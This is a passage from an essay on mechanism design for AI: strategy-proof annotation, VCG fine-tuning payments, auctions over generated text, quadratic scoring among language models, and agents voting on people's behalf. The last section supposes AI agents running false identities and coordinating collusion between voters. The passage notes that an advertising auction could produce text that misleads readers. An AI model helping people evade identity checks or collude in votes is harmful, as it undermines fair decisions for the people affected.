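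They therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategy-proof. It estimates how much weight each annotator puts on each feature and takes each feature's median weight. Because the estimates are uncertain, it then chooses the model that does best under the least favourable medians consistent with the data. Suppose a third annotator also cares only about warmth. The weights on warmth are then 0, 1 and 1, and the median stays at 1 even if the first annotator claims a weight of −100. Annotators can gain less by lying as they make more comparisons.

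The method assumes that a model can raise or lower each feature independently, which excludes trade-offs like the one between A and B. Under this assumption, once the estimates are accurate, only the sign of each median matters, so the method amounts to a majority vote on each feature.

Kleine Buening and colleagues claim that with enough annotators and comparisons, their method approaches the highest total value. Their proof relies on the median of many annotators' weights approaching the average, which is true for symmetric preferences but not for lopsided ones. If 60 per cent of annotators give a feature a weight of +1 and 40 per cent give it −5, the average is −1.4, but the median stays near +1 however many annotators there are. The method then adds a feature that does more harm than good. Like majority judgment, it resists exaggeration by ignoring how intense preferences are, even when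 the intensity is real.

### Charging for influence over a model

The VCG mechanism avoids this trade-off by charging people for the losses they cause others. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies it to groups that share the cost of adapting one language model, such as a company's departments or a city's hospitals. Each group reports its size and how much it values different outputs. The provider then trains the model to maximise the total reported value minus a penalty for moving away from the original model.

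Without charges, groups usually gain by lying. Suppose three answers are worth 1, 0.6 and 0.2 to a group. The group can report 0 instead of 0.2 for the last answer, which makes the final model less likely to give it. A group could also claim to have more members than it does. Sun and colleagues prove that under an extended form of the VCG payments, a group cannot gain by misreporting its preferences, its size or both.

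But their mechanism limits how much strength of preference can count. In one version, every group's favourite output is worth 1 to each member, and no output is worth less than 0. A hospital whose patients would be in danger and one that would be slightly inconvenienced could therefore file identical reports. A group has more influence if it has more members, but not if its members have more at stake.

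In *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models*, Dütting and colleagues (2023) describe an auction in which companies bid over the text a language model generates. Each bidder has its own language model, which assigns probabilities to the next *token* (a word or part of a word). The auction combines these probabilities and charges the bidders. An airline and a hotel could compete over the wording of a holiday recommendation, for example. The payments resemble those of a second-price auction, but the auction requires only the bidders' rankings of the possible results. *Online Advertisements with LLMs* (2023) points out that bidding on every token requires a lot of communication.

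Companies can refuse to take part if a service isn't worth the price, but members of the public may have to live with a widely used model whether or not they paid to influence it. Their offers would also reflect their wealth, and most of them would have almost no chance of changing the outcome. In an advertising auction, the people who read the text don't bid, so a mechanism that satisfies every bidder may still produce text that misleads them. A provider can also check a hospital's headcount far more easily than whether a million online accounts belong to a million people.

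Giving everyone the same budget of artificial money could remove the advantage of wealth. *Optimization-friendly generic mechanisms without money* (Braverman, 2021) combines such budgets with VCG prices in a procedure for improving a decision step by step. At each step, participants choose how much weight to put on their preferences and pay from their budgets for the effect on others. The procedure could in principle work with many optimisation methods, though Braverman doesn't apply it to training language models. If the procedure converges, honesty is approximately a best choice, but he has no general proof that it does. Someone with a lot at stake at every step would also run short of artificial money, just as Hal ran short of credits.

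### Language models that score one another

Some researchers have used quadratic voting for decisions in which the voters are AI models. In *Mixture-of-Models* (2026), Pecerskis and Smirnovs have several language models answer the same question. Each model then scores the others' anonymized answers from a budget of 100 points. The system takes the square root of every score, and the answer with the highest average wins the round. The models then receive the scores and criticisms and answer again.

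A group of three small models got 82.5 per cent of the problems right in its best round on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The best single member got 74.2 per cent. Without the quadratic budget, the group got 78.3 per cent in its best round. This is weak evidence for the square root, because the AIME has only 30 problems a year and the comparison doesn't clearly separate the effects of the square root and the budget.

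Quadratic voting is meant to make people reveal how much they care, because they have to give up something else they value. The models give up nothing outside the question and have no private stake in which answer wins. Pecerskis and Smirnovs instead use the square root to prevent *herding*, in which several mediocre models overrule one expert.

Taking the square root of each judge's points can count against an expert. Suppose one answer gets 81 points from an expert and 1 from another model, while a rival answer gets 36 points from each of its two judges. The expert's choice wins by 82 to 72 if the points are added up, but loses by 10 to 12 if their square roots are. When a question has a correct answer, the system has to identify the judge most likely to be right, and a formula designed to measure people's wishes isn't necessarily good at that.

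### When agents vote for people

AI agents could also vote on behalf of people. This would reduce the effort required of voters, which limits most of the mechanisms in earlier sections. Participants in Anthropic's public consultation voted on only a small share of the statements, but an agent could read them all. It could also calculate precisely how many votes to buy, which Kaplow and Kominers doubted people would do.

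The agent would first have to learn how strongly its owner feels. If it learned this from a few of her choices, it would face the same problem as a reward model, and if it filled the gaps with what most people want, it would lose the unusual preferences that counting intensity is meant to protect. A good agent would also vote more strategically than most people. Casella and Sanchez found that hardly anyone changed their ballot after seeing a poll, but an agent could move credits to the closest contests after every new poll. The ballots would then be a less reliable record of what people care about.

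Agents also make false identities easier to run. Each agent could write in its own style and build up a plausible history, which would make the accounts harder to link. In *Toward Web 4.0*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) survey the technical standards for AI agents on blockchains, including registers of agents' identities and reputations. They found that only 2 of 13 standards written specifically for agents were final, and they found only isolated studies of agents taking part in governance. Even a reliable register of agents wouldn't stop one person from posing as many voters unless it also showed who owned each agent.

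Organisers could instead give one budget to each verified person and let her agent spend it. That would stop her from multiplying her credits but not from colluding with others, which agents could make much easier. People would struggle to find many partners for trading votes and to trust them. Agents could search thousands of ballots for matching interests, and their owners could agree to run the same published program so that everyone knew how the others would vote.
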